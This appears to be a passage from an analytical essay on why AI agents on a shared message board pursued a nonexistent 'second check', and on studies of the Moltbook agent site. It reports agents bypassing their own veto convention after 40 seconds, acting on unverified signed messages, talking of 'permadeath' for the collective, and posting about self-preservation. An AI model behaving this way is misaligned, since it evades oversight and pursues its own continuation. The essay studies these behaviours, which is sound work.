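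A second rival explanation is that the agents simply continued in the style of the text they read. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and a program picks one and adds it. The board was already full of assignments, holds and urgent alerts by the time most agents arrived, so they may have written more of the same. This would explain how mailboxes spread. One agent found another's mailbox about seven minutes after it appeared and made its own, which eventually received 124 entries.

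It would also explain why agents sometimes followed a convention in a way that defeated its purpose. One agent announced an important action, invited vetoes, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. An agent that wanted the others' consent would have given them time to read the message. Others began signing messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

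The teammate that restored the missing file, on the other hand, used the veto in a way that served its purpose. "It continued the text" is true of both agents, but it doesn't explain why one countdown was sensible and the other useless. To predict either, we would have to know which continuation is likely. If we predict "whatever a sensible agent with this information would write", we are already using the intentional account. The text-continuation account is a real alternative only if it makes different predictions, for example that the amount and style of the text affect an agent's behavior more than whether the text is true.

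### If someone had corrected the mistake

Suppose OpenAI had told every agent, in a message the agents had good reason to trust, that there was no second check. The three accounts suggest different results.

| Account | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and goals | Agents hand in the answer, and work on the second check stops | Agents repeat the correction accurately but carry on as before |
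| Shared training | Agents keep cooperating and look for another obstacle | They stop cooperating as soon as they have nothing to gain |
| Continuing the text | Agents with long histories of old messages carry on, while new ones stop | Both groups stop equally quickly |

The belief account also predicts that agents will stop volunteering. In the inequality above, the correction raises $p$ to nearly 1 and lowers $G$ to nearly 0, since the others no longer need the information. Agents that care about the group might stay just long enough to tell the others about the correction.

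Nobody made this correction, but something similar happened on a smaller scale. The coordinator hoped, without thinking it likely, that two computer systems were connected in a way that would help it, and it sent other agents to check. They found no connection, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in that line of work. This fits the belief account better than it fits a general tendency to persist. But it is a single case, and a model continuing the text might also change the subject after a report of failure.

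A proper experiment would also have to account for the agents being copies that read each other's messages. Suppose the belief account gives a probability of 0.9 that an agent stops within an hour of the correction, and the shared-training account gives 0.3. If ten agents decide independently and all stop, the odds shift towards the belief account by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. If nine of them copy the first, the factor is only 3. The researchers should therefore use many separate boards, correct the mistake on half of them, and post an equally official message about something irrelevant on the other half, to see whether the content of the correction makes the difference. This is another test by disturbance, like the crate in the cart's corridor, except that it changes what the agents have read.

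### What the transcripts can support

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' written reasoning. The data were nearly complete, since the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their set.

Interpreting the transcripts was much harder. The investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. These agents often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about without questioning it. An analyst that does this will tend to report beliefs and goals even when a simpler rule would explain the behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models on the board, so its reading wasn't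 independent.

The investigators sometimes misread the board too. The coordinator's name began with "PHASEONE", which Wijk and colleagues at first took for a phase of some large joint project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The word came from the title of one agent's task.

They also had to rely on what agents wrote about their own reasons. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour. But they add that current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. The written reasoning is therefore better evidence for the false belief than for altruism, because the agents used the supposed second check to work out what to do next, whereas an agent could reach the same decision without remarking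 that an experiment was altruistic.

Smith and colleagues follow Dennett's view of belief. They treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us infer the third. If a dog that likes food leaves unattended food alone, we can infer something about its beliefs. We are often unsure both what a language model in conversation wants and what it believes, and it may do nothing except write. The agents on the board are an easier case because they had a known task and took actions that investigators could compare with their words.

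Another difficulty is that a model's beliefs can change with the text it receives. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model. Under normal conditions, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise, and they think the instruction had changed what it believed about itself. But when they gave models elaborate fictional scenarios, such as guarding a secret facility under the White House, telling Gemini "You can stop roleplaying now" and then asking it about itself almost always made it drop the character. So a few sentences can either change what a model believes or get it to play a role, and the resulting text may look much the same.

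Agents that wrote about "the collective" and asked volunteers to accept "permadeath" may likewise have been playing a part that the board suggested. One could test this by telling an agent to drop any role and watching what it does next. If it stopped talking about the collective but still tried to satisfy the second check, that would show that the talk was part of a role but that the agent really believed in the check, at least in the sense that matters for prediction.

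Particular runs of the model held the belief in the check, and a fresh copy that hadn't read about the test presumably would not have. The model's training explains what all the copies tended to do, and the text in each copy's context explains what it believed at the time. Shared training and false belief are therefore parts of one explanation more than rival explanations.

### From one model to many agents

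Researchers might one day settle what an agent believes by looking inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give three conditions for a pattern of activity in a neural network to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the network must use this information, and it must be possible to change the pattern so that the network gets the thing wrong. If a pattern for "someone will check how I got this answer" met these conditions, and removing it made an agent hand in its work, that would be strong evidence that the agent was not just imitating the style of the board.

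But Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that explaining a single model is enough to explain a system built from models. An agent consists of a model, its tools, its stored notes and the program that runs it. What looks like knowledge inside the model may only point to something stored elsewhere. For example, an agent on the board might represent only that the coordinator's notes cover a topic, with all the detail in a file. They add that systems of many agents may have properties that studying one agent doesn't explain, as with a flock of birds or a well-functioning market.

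Nothing inside the model explains why one copy became the coordinator, since that depended on its task, its large budget and the notes it received. This is a good reason to study the board as well as the model, but it doesn't show that we need to attribute beliefs and goals to the group itself. Researchers also had to look beyond a single member to explain trails and swarms, and they did so by adding rules for how simple members affect one another.

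The agents often understood the group poorly. The agent that opened the board concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, and apparently didn't fully realise that its own message had inspired them. As Castelfranchi and Conte would expect, its message could start the collaboration without the agent knowing it had this effect. We can explain how the board grew by counting who read which message and replied, but to explain why its members then spent days on a useless problem, we need to know what they took the message to mean.

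### Moltbook

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a public discussion site for AI agents that people can read but not post on. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 122,438 posts from the site's first days. They explicitly adopted Dennett's intentional stance as a method, to interpret posts as coherent actions instead of mere predictions of the next word.

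Li and colleagues kept 106,136 posts in English for analysis. A program sorted the titles into 150 clusters of similar meaning, which two of the researchers named and grouped into six themes. Consciousness and identity made up 31 percent of posts, code and infrastructure 22 percent, and tokens and markets 18 percent. Other programs classified the tone of the posts. About 65 percent were neutral, but most greetings and other posts about joining the community were positive. The researchers also mapped who commented on whom. Half the posts received two comments or fewer, while one received 20,209. A few agents attracted much of the attention, and pairs of agents seldom replied to each other.

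None of these results depends on the intentional stance. A researcher who considered the posts meaningless would get the same comment counts, and the same programs would assign the same tones. Only some of the labels would change. One cluster's label, "Agents Observing Sentience to Seek Karma Reinforcement", attributes an aim to the posts' authors (karma is the site's measure of approval). "Posts about sentience that mention karma" would describe the same posts without doing so.

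The stance matters more when Li and colleagues interpret individual posts. One agent wrote that it had checked its scheduled jobs, and Li and colleagues suggest that it treated maintenance as a survival instinct. Another wrote that it wanted to pay its own server bills, which they interpret as a strategy for self-preservation. But their data consist of posts, comments and profiles, so they can't compare these statements with what the agents did elsewhere. The data provide only one part of Smith and colleagues' triad, and that part is limited to writing. An agent could produce either post because its owner asked for it or because stories about AI often contain such lines.

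One of Li and colleagues' examples even supports the simpler explanation. A new agent announced that it had just "hatched" and wanted to know how the others were doing. They take this as a sign that it put socialising ahead of tasks instead of waiting for a prompt. But the agent wrote in the same post that finding out how the others were doing was the first thing its human had asked it to do.
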